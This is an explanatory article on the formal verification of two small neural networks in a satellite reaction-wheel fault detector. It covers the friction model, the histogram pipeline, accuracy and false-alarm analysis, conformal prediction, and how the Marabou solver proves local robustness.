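# Formal verification of a neural network for satellite fault detection: what it guarantees and where it stops

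## The reaction wheel, its faults and the classifier

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. In 2025, researchers at the French technology group Thales and at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm applied it to part of a satellite fault detector. The detector takes measurements from a reaction wheel, a motor-driven flywheel whose changes of speed turn the satellite, and classifies the wheel as healthy or as showing one of four anomalies. Two small neural networks do part of the classifying. The researchers used a solver named Marabou to determine, one example at a time, whether small changes to a network's input can change its answer (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025, *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*).

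The solver's proofs cover only the two networks. An operator on the ground also depends on an estimate of the friction in the wheel, a search for sudden jumps in that friction, and simple thresholds that identify two of the four anomalies.

### The wheel and its bearings

An electric motor turns the satellite one way by accelerating the flywheel the other way, because total angular momentum stays constant. Thrusters can also turn a satellite, but Penacho Riveiros, Bastianello and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physics-Informed Detection of Friction Anomalies in Satellite Reaction Wheels* that wheels are more accurate and use no propellant, which is important on long missions. Controlling all three axes of rotation takes at least three wheels, and satellites commonly carry four, partly in case one fails.

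A reaction wheel spins for most of its life, and the wear is concentrated in its bearings. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Categorization for Satellite Reaction Wheels* (Penacho Riveiros, Xing and colleagues, 2024) uses as its example a wheel in which magnets drive the disc, so the disc touches the rest of the satellite only at the bearings. Inside a bearing, balls roll between an inner and an outer ring on a film of lubricant. The metal deforms slightly under load and the lubricant moves about, so the friction can change abruptly. Wheel failures reduced what NASA's Kepler telescope and Dawn asteroid probe could do.

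Nobody has fully explained why reaction wheels fail, and a wheel has too few sensors to show the state of its bearings directly. But friction usually changes before a failure, and on-board sensors can detect this. A warning gives ground control time to switch to another way of controlling the satellite's orientation or to try to restore the wheel. The operators of the X-ray telescope XMM-Newton, for example, re-lubricated its wheels in flight. Some changes in friction do not lead to failure, so a useful detector has to distinguish between changes, not just report that something is unusual.

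### On-board fault handling and the ULTIMATE project

Spacecraft already carry functions for fault detection, isolation (locating the fault) and recovery, known as FDIR. According to Airbus Defence and Space (2022), a satellite usually responds to a fault by first switching from the suspect unit to a spare. If that does not fix the problem, it enters safe mode, a protective state meant to prevent the loss of the mission. Detection traditionally relies on thresholds, so a reading outside its permitted range triggers the response. Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues (2025), at TU Delft and Airbus, call such techniques reliable but limited. For example, a threshold on bearing friction catches a wheel whose friction is already high but misses one whose friction is still moderate and has begun to jump in an unusual way.

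According to *ULTIMATE*, a page on the European AI research platform AI4Europe, Thales Alenia Space, the group's satellite manufacturer, wanted to add that earlier kind of warning by extending classical FDIR with preventive monitoring and prognostics. Other recent work analyses telemetry on the ground to help operations teams, but the company wanted to run the analysis on the satellite itself, where the software has access to all the on-board parameters.

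The work was part of ULTIMATE, an EU research project coordinated by Thales. The project ran from October 2022 to September 2025 with a budget of about €3.5 million, according to *ULTIMATE Project*, a page by the Polish partner Łukasiewicz-PIAP. It focused on "hybrid" AI, which combines learning from data with knowledge of physics. *Trustworthy AI for industries*, the European Commission's CORDIS record of the project, lists satellite failure detection as a use case alongside robots in logistics. The satellite work was meant to relieve people on the ground, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers progress to March 2024. By then the partners had built first versions of their models but had not yet evaluated them.

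ESA's (2025) summary of a study on satellite constellations names two obstacles to using AI for FDIR. Data from satellites in operation lack the resolution needed for training on the ground, and a detector must be robust to operating conditions, some of which engineers may not have tested or simulated. Thales Alenia Space addressed the lack of suitable data with a detailed simulator, which supplied the labelled examples that Penacho Riveiros and colleagues used. The detector may still meet conditions outside those examples, and there a proof has an advantage over a test.

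### The friction model

The detector starts from two series of numbers, the wheel's spin rate ω_k in radians per second and its friction torque f_k in millinewton-metres, where k is the measurement number. A run in the Thales Alenia Space data covers a few hours and contains about 80,000 measurements.

Software estimates the friction torque from the wheel's spin rate and motor current, because no sensor measures it. The wheel's inertia times its acceleration gives the total torque on the wheel, the current gives the motor's share, and the remainder is friction. The friction series therefore contains some estimation error before the detector processes it.

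The physics in the detector consists of one equation:

f_k = f_d,k sign(ω_k) + f_v ω_k + v_k

The first term is dry friction, which comes from contact between solid surfaces in the bearing. Its size f_d,k does not depend on how fast the wheel spins, and sign(ω_k) is simply +1 or −1 according to the direction of rotation. The second term is viscous friction, the drag of the lubricant, which grows in proportion to the spin rate with coefficient f_v. The last term, v_k, is random noise with an average of zero. On a plot of friction against spin rate, dry friction is the height at which the line starts and viscous friction is its slope. To take invented figures, a wheel with a dry friction of 2 and a viscous coefficient of 0.05 has a friction torque of 2 + 0.05 × 40 = 4 millinewton-metres at 40 radians per second. (The 2024 paper from KTH writes both friction terms with a minus sign, because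 friction opposes the motion. The model is otherwise the same.)

Dry friction has the index k because it can jump from one measurement to the next. Jumps also occur in healthy wheels, perhaps because oil collects in a small pocket or a part of the bearing shifts, so a jump does not prove a fault. Viscous friction, f_v, has no index because the model treats it as constant over a run. Temperature, pressure and age all affect the lubricant, but too slowly to matter within a few hours.

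When Penacho Riveiros and colleagues fitted a single value of dry friction to each whole run, the average error beyond what noise explains was 0.13, on a scale where the lowest friction in the data is about 1. Fitting a new value after each jump reduced the error to about 0.0025. They warn that any model with more freedom to fit would bring some of that improvement, but a fifty-fold reduction is hard to explain by that alone. Longuet and colleagues still call a real wheel significantly more complex than the equation, and treat the model as a good foundation once they combine it with labelled data.

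### From raw measurements to two histograms

The data pipeline turns these two series into inputs for the classifier. It first looks for changepoints, the moments when dry friction jumps to a new level. The software fits the friction equation to a short window of measurements and moves the window along the run. The equation fits well while dry friction is constant, so where the fit gets worse, the software records a changepoint and splits the run. A longer window averages out more noise, but the designers must keep it shorter than the gap between neighbouring jumps. The search can miss a jump or report a false one, and either error affects every later step.

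The 2026 paper from KTH gives a sharper version of this test, which compares how probable the measurements are with and without a jump at a given moment. Unlike the verified detector, its design adds a step that attributes each jump to one of several processes inside the bearing, and its last stage uses support vector machines, a simpler type of classifier, instead of neural networks. The paper is a good guide to the physics and the data, but the account by Longuet and colleagues is a better source for the structure of the detector that Marabou was applied to.

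Once the run is split at its changepoints, the software estimates the dry and viscous friction coefficients for each interval. Ordinary linear regression is enough because the equation is linear in both coefficients. The software then averages each coefficient over all the intervals, weighting them equally regardless of length, to get a mean dry friction and a mean viscous friction for the run.

The means don't show jumps in friction, which characterize two of the anomalies, C and D. To capture these jumps, the software calculates the change in dry friction from each interval to the next and sorts the changes by size into two histograms. Anomaly C appears as a rise in friction followed by a fall of about the same size. The software looks for such pairs, enters the size of each rise in the C histogram and discards the matching fall. It puts all remaining jumps in the D histogram.

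Suppose, again with invented figures, that dry friction over five successive intervals is 1.0, 1.5, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6. The jumps are +0.5, −0.5, +0.2 and +0.4. The first two form a pair, so the C histogram gets a single entry at 0.5. The other two go into the D histogram, which holds relative frequencies, so each makes up half of the total.

A real run has more jumps than this, but still few. Penacho Riveiros and colleagues found an average of about 26 changepoints per run in the Thales Alenia Space data, with a standard deviation of 10. Some 80,000 pairs of measurements thus become a couple of dozen jumps. These are split between two histograms, so adding or removing one jump can shift a noticeable share of a histogram's weight. The histograms discard the order and timing of the jumps, except where the pairing uses them.

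### The order of decisions

Longuet and colleagues anonymised the four anomalies for confidentiality, so their physical causes are not public. But anomaly C resembles the short-lived rises in friction that the KTH group models, whose suspected cause is pockets of oil. Each anomaly has three urgency levels, and level 3 means the wheel is most likely to break down soon. With the nominal (healthy) state, the classifier has thirteen possible outputs.

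| Anomaly | What changes in the wheel | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| A | Mean dry friction rises | Thresholds: A3 at the start, A1 and A2 at the end |
| B | Mean viscous friction rises | Thresholds, at the start |
| C | Dry friction rises, then falls by about as much | First neural network, from the C histogram |
| D | The remaining jumps in dry friction follow an unusual distribution | Second neural network, from the D histogram |

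The classifier applies four modules in a fixed order, much like a decision tree, and stops at the first one that classifies the run. The first module compares the two means with thresholds to identify A3 and all three levels of B. If it finds none of these, the run goes to the network for C. If that network finds no anomaly C, the run goes to the network for D. If the run is still unclassified, the last module applies another set of thresholds to the means to separate A1, A2 and nominal.

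Anomaly A is split between the two ends of the sequence because A, C and D all act on dry friction. A mild rise in the mean could be a low-urgency A or a side effect of the jumps that mark C or D, so a threshold at the start would label some C and D runs as A1 or A2 before either network had processed them. The rise in A3 is large enough to identify it at the start.

Each network receives only the runs that earlier modules let through. If the first threshold misclassifies a run with anomaly C as anomaly B, the network for C never receives that run, so a proof of that network's robustness does not rule out the error.

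### The two networks

Both networks take one histogram as input, pass it through one hidden layer of 10 neurons, and output four numbers. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum z through a fixed function. In these networks the function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which changes negative sums to zero and leaves positive sums as they are. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs match the labelled examples as closely as possible.

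The four outputs are class scores, not probabilities. Each is a weighted sum of the ten hidden values plus a constant. The classes are "no C", C1, C2 and C3 for the C network, and "no D", D1, D2 and D3 for the D network. The network's answer is the class with the highest score, however small the margin.

Such a network is very small by current standards. If a histogram has M bins and every neuron connects to all of them, the network has 10M + 54 adjustable numbers. The small size suits both an on-board computer and the solver, Marabou. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so the whole network is piecewise linear, and with only ten neurons Marabou can always reach a definite answer.

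### What counts as an error, and what local robustness means

A detector of this kind can miss a fault or raise a false alarm, and a missed fault is worse. It leaves the operators with no chance to act, and since repair in orbit is seldom feasible, the loss of a wheel may end the mission. A false alarm takes up ground staff's time. Longuet and colleagues therefore want to avoid missed faults above all, but they still treat false alarms as a problem, since the project is meant to reduce the workload on the ground. Confusing one urgency level with another is usually less serious than either error. If a C2 is classified as a C1, ground staff still learn of the anomaly, but with less urgency than it deserves.

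Tests on labelled data show how often each error occurs, and the detector does well on them. But they cover only runs that somebody has simulated and labelled. A slightly noisier sensor would produce a slightly different run, and the tests do not show how the classifier would respond to it. Formal verification can show this, within limits, because it covers every input in a set, including those that nobody has generated.

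The property that Longuet and colleagues chose to verify is local robustness, also called stability. A classifier is locally robust at a given input if every input within a stated perturbation of it receives the same class. In symbols:

for every x in P_ε(s), Class(x) = Class(s)

Here s is the original input, and P_ε(s) is the set of all inputs that a chosen disturbance, such as added noise, can produce from s at strength ε. A single x in that set that the classifier assigns to a different class is a counterexample and refutes the property.

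This definition of robustness applies to one input s at a time, so a proof for one run does not carry over to the next. It also does not require Class(s) to be correct. A network that gave the same answer to every input would be robust but useless, which is why Longuet and colleagues verified only around runs that the detector already classified correctly. The definition can also be stricter than the operator needs, because a change from C1 to C2 violates it just as a change from C1 to "no C" does, although only the second would silence the alarm.

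Longuet and colleagues state the property with s as the raw time series, since noise and sensor faults affect the raw data. Marabou, however, needs a set of histograms, with a lower and an upper limit for each bin. The data pipeline that turns the time series into histograms is Python code with calculations too complex for the verification tools they knew of, and they had no formal way to propagate the set P_ε(s) through it.

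## Accuracy on labelled test data

Longuet and colleagues first tested the detector on time series whose correct class they already knew. The data contain 5,221 series: 2,000 nominal, 683 with anomaly A, 871 with B, 792 with C and 875 with D. The series for each anomaly are split equally among the three urgency levels. The researchers used 40% of the data to set the thresholds and train the two networks, then ran the whole detector on a validation set. If that set is the remaining 60%, it has about 1,200 nominal series and about 175 at each urgency level of anomaly D.

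### Sensitivity and positive predictive value

Sensitivity is the share of series with a given status that the detector recognises as such. Positive predictive value is the share of the detector's verdicts of that status that are correct. In symbols:

S(X) = N_c(X) / N(X) and PPV(X) = N_c(X) / N_all(X)

N(X) is the number of series whose true status is X, N_all(X) is the number the detector labels X, and N_c(X) is the number in both groups. When X is "any anomaly", low sensitivity means missed faults and a low predictive value means false alarms.

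For all four anomalies together, the detector has a sensitivity of 99.6% and a positive predictive value of 97.1%. Sensitivity is 98.0% for A, 99.8% for B and 100% for both C and D. When the urgency level also has to be right, sensitivity drops to 97.4% at level 1, 92.8% at level 2 and 96.3% at level 3.

The predictive value of 97.1% for the detector as a whole is hard to reconcile with the other results. The values for the separate anomalies are 98.0% for A, 100% for B, 100% for C and 97.4% for D. The pooled value cannot be lower than the lowest of these, because every alarm belongs to one of the four groups and confusing two anomalies no longer counts as an error. The class counts and confusion rates give a pooled value of about 98.8%. The same calculation gives a predictive value of about 96% at urgency level 1, where the paper reports 86.6%. Perhaps the summary figures come from a different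 run. The discrepancy is small for the detector as a whole, but the table of confusions is the better guide to its errors.

### Where the errors occur

A confusion matrix records, for each true status, how the detector's answers were distributed. The one in the paper by Longuet and colleagues comes down to the following, in percent of the series with each true status:

| True status | Correct | Errors |
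|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 98.1 | A1 0.9, D1 0.6, D2 0.2, D3 0.2 |
| A1 | 92.1 | Nominal 6.7, A2 1.1 |
| A2 | 95.6 | A1 3.1, D1 1.3 |
| A3 | 99.4 | A2 0.6 |
| B1 | 99.4 | Nominal 0.6 |
| B2 | 99.4 | B1 0.6 |
| B3, C1, C3 | 100 | None |
| C2 | 98 | C3 2 |
| D1 | 95.6 | D2 4.4 |
| D2 | 79.7 | D3 19.2, D1 1.1 |
| D3 | 85.6 | D2 14.4 |

The detector classified 6.7% of the series in A1, the mildest rise in dry friction, as nominal. The only other faults it missed were in 0.6% of the B1 series. Simple thresholds on the mean friction coefficients decide both cases, so proofs about the neural networks cannot rule out these errors. The networks missed no C or D series in the test.

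False alarms on nominal series come from two sources. The last set of thresholds labels 0.9% of these series as A1, and the network for D labels another 1.0% as D at some level. The network for C raises no false alarms.

The largest errors are between D2 and D3. The network for D grades 19.2% of D2 series as D3, which overstates their urgency, and 14.4% of D3 series as D2. The second error is more dangerous because it understates the urgency.

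### When faults are rare

About 62% of the labelled series contain an anomaly. In orbit the share would be far smaller, and the positive predictive value depends heavily on it. If p is the share of anomalous windows (stretches of a few hours that the detector analyses at a time), S the sensitivity and F the false alarm rate on healthy windows, then

PPV = S·p / (S·p + F·(1 − p))

The confusion matrix gives F = 1.9%, the share of healthy windows that set off an alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that one window in 1,000 contains a fault. Out of 100,000 windows, 100 then contain a fault, and the detector flags nearly all of them. About 1,900 of the 99,900 healthy windows also set off an alarm, so only about 5% of the alarms are real.

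The detector is no worse in this example, and its sensitivity is still 99.6%, but it checks many more healthy windows and so has more chances to raise a false alarm. A satellite with four wheels and a window of four hours (also an assumption) would produce 24 windows a day and a false alarm about every two days. That is a modest burden for one satellite but a considerable one for an operator with a hundred.

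The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real at this fault rate. A validation set with 1,200 nominal series is too small to confirm such a rate, because a detector that met it would produce only about one false alarm in the whole test. The designers could lower the rate by moving the thresholds, but the detector would then usually miss more faults. Penacho Riveiros and colleagues made the false positive rate an adjustable parameter in their 2024 predecessor of the detector.

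Another remedy is to wait for a second alarm from the same wheel. If false alarms were independent, two in a row would occur in about 0.04% of pairs of successive windows from a healthy wheel. They are unlikely to be independent, because a healthy wheel with slightly unusual friction will probably still have it four hours later. The validation figures cover each series separately, so they cannot show how much a second alarm would help.

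### Finite samples and simulated wheels

The detector caught every series with anomaly C in the validation set, which would contain about 475 of them, but its true miss rate could still be above zero. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.6% would have about a one in twenty chance of catching them all. The test therefore makes a miss rate well above 0.6% implausible, but it can't rule out a lower one or show which series the detector would miss.

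This calculation also assumes that future series resemble the test series. The 2026 companion paper by Penacho Riveiros and colleagues uses data from the Thales Alenia Space simulator. Longuet and colleagues treat their data as confidential, but they refer to the companion paper for the full algorithm, so their series very probably come from the same simulator. Neither paper reports a test on a wheel in flight.

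Simulated data are easier to label accurately because the simulator's operators know which anomaly they put into a run, whereas an engineer looking at telemetry from orbit may never learn the condition of the bearing. But training and validation series from one simulator share its simplifications, so a classifier can do well on both by learning features that real wheels lack. Each simulated series also contains at most one anomaly. A worn bearing could plausibly have two, and the detector tested by Longuet and colleagues stops at the first one it finds.

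The changepoint search, on which every later step depends, is especially hard to check. The Thales Alenia Space data do not mark the true jumps in friction, so Penacho Riveiros and colleagues tested their search on artificial series in which they could place the jumps themselves. Those series contain only dry friction, viscous friction and Gaussian noise. The researchers caution that imperfections in real data may trigger additional false changepoints that no threshold can avoid. Such errors affect the validation figures only as often as the simulator produces those imperfections.

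### The version with support vector machines

The companion paper gives a second set of accuracy figures, for the version of the detector that uses linear support vector machines. Each machine multiplies every input by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant and takes the sign of the total. This divides the inputs with a single flat boundary, whereas a network with a hidden layer can produce a boundary that bends. Penacho Riveiros and colleagues trained one machine for each anomaly, to decide only whether it is present, not how urgent it is.

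The researchers trained on 20% of the data, validated on the other 80%, and repeated this with 30 random splits. The detector found three of the anomalies in about 95% of cases and the fourth in 100%. The largest variation between splits was around 5%. Longuet and colleagues give only one confusion matrix, so they provide no measure of this variation. The detector most often confused the two anomalies that involve jumps in friction, reporting one in 14% of the series that contained the other. The researchers attribute this to the step that assigns each jump to a process in the bearing, which sometimes chooses the wrong process.

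The April 2026 revision gives the same overall accuracy, about 95%, and adds a false positive rate below 3%. If that rate were 3% and one window in 1,000 were anomalous, as before, only about 3% of alarms would be real.

The difference between 95% and 99.6% does not measure the benefit of neural networks. The 99.6% counts any anomaly verdict on an anomalous series as a success, even if the detector names the wrong anomaly. The two versions also differ in their training share and in how they process the jumps. A fair comparison would change only the classifier.

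### Guarantees from held-out data

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to produce a guarantee about error rates. *Satellite reaction wheels fault detection based on normalized conformal prediction intervals*, a January 2026 preprint from the Spanish research centre Tecnalia and the University of Deusto, applies it to friction in reaction wheels. A model predicts how much friction a healthy wheel should have, and the detector flags measurements that deviate too far from that prediction.

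In the method's basic form, engineers train a model on one part of the healthy data and set aside another part, the calibration set. For each calibration measurement, they calculate a nonconformity score, such as the absolute difference between predicted and actual friction. They sort the n scores in ascending order and take the score q at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated error rate. The prediction interval for a new measurement is the predicted friction plus or minus q. With 999 calibration measurements and α = 1%, q is the 990th smallest score.

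Coverage is the probability that such an interval contains the true value. Here it is at least 99%, so a healthy measurement has at most a 1% chance of falling outside the interval and looking anomalous. This holds even if the model is poor. *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression* (2023) applies the method to a standard statistical model whose own 95% intervals can contain fewer than 95% of the true values, and obtains the required coverage even when the model is completely wrong. However, a poor model produces wide intervals, which let more faults pass as normal.

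The Tecnalia preprint uses the normalized form, which divides each error by an estimate of how hard the prediction is. This makes the interval wider where friction is hard to predict and narrower elsewhere. According to *Symbolic Regression of Confidence Intervals for Conformal Prediction* (2026), this avoids the fixed width of standard intervals but can lead to overfitting. The Tecnalia design combines normalized intervals with a small neural network and symbolic regression, a search for an explicit formula that fits the data. The choice of score also affects how well the method works when data are scarce, which Kato, Tax and Loog (2024) study in *Inductive Conformal Prediction under Data Scarcity*.

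The coverage guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration measurements and the new one must be equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. Successive friction measurements generally don't, because dry friction stays at its new level after a jump, and one large prediction error tends to follow another. Entire runs from separately simulated wheels come much closer to satisfying it. But if engineers calibrate on simulated runs and then monitor a wheel in orbit, any difference between the simulator and the real wheel that affects the scores breaks exchangeability.

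Even with perfect exchangeability, raising an alarm for every measurement outside a 99% interval would be useless, because a healthy run of 80,000 measurements could produce 800 false alarms. The Tecnalia detector instead raises alarms using a sliding window over the incoming data. The preprint covers 12 types of anomaly and reports that concentrating the evaluation windows on the anomalies resolves certain limitations of conformal detection. This claim concerns detection performance and does not by itself extend the guarantee for single measurements to window-based alarms. To extend the guarantee, engineers would have to calibrate the window's score on comparable healthy windows.

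*Anomaly Detection*, Laxhammar's chapter on the general method, states the guarantee that the rate of detected anomalies is well calibrated if the data are independent and come from one distribution. This limits false alarms but not missed faults, because the calibration uses only healthy data and an anomaly may produce friction well inside the normal interval. The guarantee is also an average over many measurements, so a particular healthy wheel could set off an alarm every time even if the overall error rate is 1%.

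## Proofs about the neural network alone

A proof from the solver Marabou shows that the network assigns the same class to every point in a box around one histogram. If that is false, Marabou returns a point where the class changes. The proof covers every point in the box, whereas a conformal guarantee limits how often a detector errs on average. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how the program converts the network and the property into equations and inequalities, then searches for a solution.

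### Turning the property into a search

A box contains infinitely many histograms, so no program can run the network on each of them. Marabou looks for a violation instead. Suppose the network classifies a histogram as C1, and let u_k and v_k be the lowest and highest values of bin k in the box. The property is

for every h with u_k ≤ h_k ≤ v_k in each bin k, Class(h) = C1

and its negation is

there is an h with u_k ≤ h_k ≤ v_k in each bin k, and Class(h) ≠ C1

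An h that satisfies the negation is a counterexample. If no such h exists, the property holds for the whole box.

Marabou needs the network in the same form, as constraints on variables. Each histogram bin, each neuron's sum z, each neuron's output a and each class score gets a variable. Training has already fixed the weights, so the equations for the sums and scores are linear. The ReLUs are not linear, but each a = max(0, z) is a choice between two linear cases:

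active: z ≥ 0 and a = z

inactive: z ≤ 0 and a = 0

Linear constraints can also describe a wrong output. For example, the network outputs C2 when the score for C2 is at least as high as each of the other three scores.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes constraints that combine logical choices, such as "active or inactive", with arithmetic, and determines whether any set of values satisfies them all. If such a set exists, the problem is satisfiable, and the input values are a counterexample to the property. If none exists, the problem is unsatisfiable, which proves the property.

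### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take an invented network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes:

a1 = ReLU(h1 − h2) and a2 = ReLU(h2 − h1)

y1 = a1 and y2 = a2 + 0.1

At the input (0.6, 0.3), the hidden values are 0.3 and 0, so the scores are y1 = 0.3 and y2 = 0.1, and the network outputs class 1. A counterexample is a point in the box where y2 ≥ y1.

If both inputs vary by ±0.05, h1 is at least 0.55 and h2 is at most 0.35, so h1 − h2 is at least 0.20. The first ReLU is active throughout this box of inputs and the second is inactive, which leaves y1 = h1 − h2 and y2 = 0.1. A counterexample would need h1 − h2 ≤ 0.1, which no point in the box satisfies, so the network is robust there.

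In a box of ±0.12, the smallest value of h1 − h2 is 0.48 − 0.42 = 0.06. This is positive, so both ReLUs stay in the same state, but it is below 0.1. At (0.48, 0.42) the scores are 0.06 and 0.1, so the network answers class 2, which makes that point a counterexample. In general, the smallest difference in a box of ±r is 0.3 − 2r, so every box with r below 0.1 is safe and every box with r above 0.1 contains a counterexample.

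With ±0.2, h1 − h2 ranges from −0.1 to 0.7. Either ReLU can be active or inactive, so no single set of linear equations describes the network over the whole box. To cover all of it, the solver has to split the problem into two cases:

- If h1 ≥ h2, the scores are h1 − h2 and 0.1, as before. The point (0.48, 0.42) is still a counterexample.
- If h1 ≤ h2, the scores are 0 and h2 − h1 + 0.1. Every point in this case is a counterexample. At (0.4, 0.5), for example, the scores are 0 and 0.2.

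The solver can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample in either case, because one is enough to refute the property. To prove the property, it must rule out counterexamples in both cases.

### How Marabou limits the splitting

Splitting takes a lot of computation, so Marabou first calculates how large or small each variable can become. Suppose the question is whether y1 + y2 can exceed 0.85 in the ±0.2 box. The first hidden value is at most 0.7 and the second at most 0.1. These limits give y1 + y2 ≤ 0.9, which doesn't rule out a sum above 0.85. A split would rule it out, because the sum is at most 0.8 when h1 ≥ h2 and at most 0.2 when h1 ≤ h2.

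A better bound makes the split unnecessary. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

The difference z = h1 − h2 lies between −0.1 and 0.7. The formula gives a1 ≤ 0.875z + 0.0875. The second neuron's sum is −z, so a2 ≤ −0.125z + 0.0875. Adding these bounds gives a1 + a2 ≤ 0.75z + 0.175, which is at most 0.7, so y1 + y2 ≤ 0.8. This bound is tighter because the calculation uses the fact that both neurons depend on the same z, so they cannot both reach their maximum at once. By default, Marabou runs this type of analysis, known as DeepPoly or CROWN, whenever it enters a new case.

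If some ReLUs remain undecided, Marabou temporarily replaces them with looser linear limits, such as the line above. If the looser constraints have no solution, the current case contains no counterexample. Otherwise, the solver adjusts the values to reduce how far they violate the true ReLUs. If the violation reaches zero, it has found a real solution. If it cannot reduce the violation to zero, it splits on the ReLU that most affects the violation and repeats the procedure for the active and inactive cases.

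Marabou searches until it finds a counterexample or rules out every case. It rules out a case by finding a contradiction between linear constraints. In the ±0.05 box, h1 − h2 must be at least 0.20 for the input to lie in the box, but at most 0.10 for the class to change. Marabou can record these contradictions in a tree of cases, which a separate checker then verifies.

### Soundness and completeness

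A solver is sound if its definite answers are always correct, so it never declares a property proved when a counterexample exists. It is complete if it always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. A program that only calculated separate limits for y1 and y2 would be sound but incomplete, because it would never give a wrong answer about the toy network but would sometimes answer "unknown".

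Wu and colleagues describe Marabou's procedure as sound and complete for linear and piecewise-linear constraints, which include ReLU networks. The procedure is complete because it splits the problem into cases by ReLU state. A network has finitely many ReLUs, and the problem is linear once the state of each is known. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid cannot be divided into finitely many linear pieces, so Marabou may fail to reach an answer for networks that use them. Soundness applies to the procedure as described, and rounding errors or bugs in the solver can still produce a wrong result.

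### The queries for the reaction wheel

Longuet and colleagues ran one query for each wrong class. For a histogram that the network classifies as C1, Marabou checks separately whether the box contains a point classified as "no C", as C2 or as C3. If all three queries are unsatisfiable, the network is robust in that box. A solution to any of them disproves robustness there.

Each query has 13 constraints over 60 variables. The researchers do not break these numbers down, but ten ReLUs and three comparisons between scores would make 13. If the neurons' sums, their outputs and the four scores account for 24 variables, about 36 remain for the histogram bins, and the network has roughly 400 weights and constants. Ten ReLUs allow at most 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of active and inactive. Marabou could solve a linear problem for every combination and still finish, so its answer is always conclusive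 here.

Separate queries also show which errors are possible. A single query for "any class other than C1" could return a change to C2 and miss a more dangerous change to "no C".

In one published example, the detector classifies a run as C1. Longuet and colleagues added Gaussian noise at 0.5% of the signal's amplitude ten times and drew a box, which they call an envelope, around the resulting histograms. Marabou found a histogram inside the box that the network classifies as C2, so the network is not robust there, even though the noise was weak.

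This counterexample only overstates the urgency of a real anomaly, and it does not show how likely the error is. Marabou returns a point that satisfies the constraints, which need not be the most probable one or the nearest to the original histogram. Nearly all the other points in the box could be C1. Engineers can still learn from the histogram by checking which bins changed and how close the scores are.

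### What a proof adds to testing

A proof covers every point in the box, including small regions that tests can miss. In the toy network's ±0.12 box, the counterexamples fill a small triangle in one corner, about 1.4% of the area, and 100 random points would have about a one in four chance of missing them all. With ±0.101, the triangle shrinks to about 1/20,000 of the box's area, and even 1,000 random points would probably all miss it. Marabou would find a counterexample in either box by solving a small linear problem.

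Testing becomes harder as the number of inputs grows. A box with 36 varying bins has 2^36 corners, or about 69 billion, and a counterexample need not be at a corner. A directed search, which uses the network's scores to move towards a change of class, is much better at finding counterexamples than random sampling, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

### What a proof leaves out

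The proof assumes that the original label is correct. Longuet and colleagues started from correctly classified runs, but this only establishes that the label is right for the original histogram. Near the border between two urgency levels, part of the box may represent wheels that have reached C2, and a constant answer of C1 would be wrong for those wheels.

The proof also depends on the choice of box. The researchers built each box from perturbed copies of a run. The proof does not cover noise that produces a histogram outside the box, and a counterexample inside the box may be a histogram that no noise could produce.

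The proofs do not cover the threshold rules for anomalies A and B. These rules would be easy to verify if the mean dry friction had known lower and upper limits, since comparing both limits with the thresholds would show whether the verdict can change. Those limits are hard to prove because the means come from the same unverified data pipeline as the histograms.

The modules operate in sequence, so a verdict of D2 is stable only if the first thresholds and the C network also continue to pass the run on. Longuet and colleagues verified the two networks separately and report no result for the two combined.

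### Why the cost grows with undecided ReLUs

Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so n of them can produce up to 2^n cases. Ten can produce up to 1,024, but 300 can produce up to about 2 × 10^90, far more than any computer could process one by one.

The width of the box determines how many ReLUs are undecided. Suppose a neuron's sum is z at the centre of the box, its weights are w_k, and bin k can move by r_k in either direction. The ReLU can change state within the box only if

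Σ |w_k| r_k > |z|

In the toy network, both weights into each ReLU have size 1 and |z| is 0.3. A box of ±0.12 can change z by at most 0.24, which is less than 0.3, so both ReLUs keep their state. A box of ±0.2 can change z by up to 0.4, which leaves both undecided. A large network with a narrow box can therefore be easier to verify than a small network with a wide one.

Test problems from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, support this explanation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, Relusplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided ReLUs. The rewriting doesn't change whether the property holds, but it makes the property harder to verify.

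Verification can be hard even for a network with a single hidden layer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes another test set, which encodes 3-SAT logic puzzles in ReLU networks. A 3-SAT puzzle consists of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and solving it means choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. Half of the network calculates whether the clauses hold, and the other half rejects inputs other than 0 and 1, so a counterexample to the network's property is a solution to the puzzle. No known method solves all 3-SAT puzzles quickly, so no known method can quickly verify every ReLU network with one hidden layer.

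In this encoding, a puzzle with v variables and c clauses needs c + 2v hidden neurons. A puzzle with three variables and four clauses, which a person can solve by hand, needs ten. The reaction wheel's networks are easy to verify because of their small size, not their single hidden layer.

### What solvers can handle now

Solvers do far better on most practical networks than in the worst case. The networks in the 2025 and 2026 competitions range from about 100 weights and constants to 138 million. The largest, an image classifier called VGG16, is easier to verify than its size suggests because some of its queries change only one pixel.

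In 2026 the main track had 3,373 queries, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It also won in 2025, when it solved 2,575, but the increase does not measure progress because the main track grew from 16 sets of problems to 24. The table gives the best result by any tool on some of the 2026 sets.

| Task of the networks | Weights and constants | Inputs | Queries solved |
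|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
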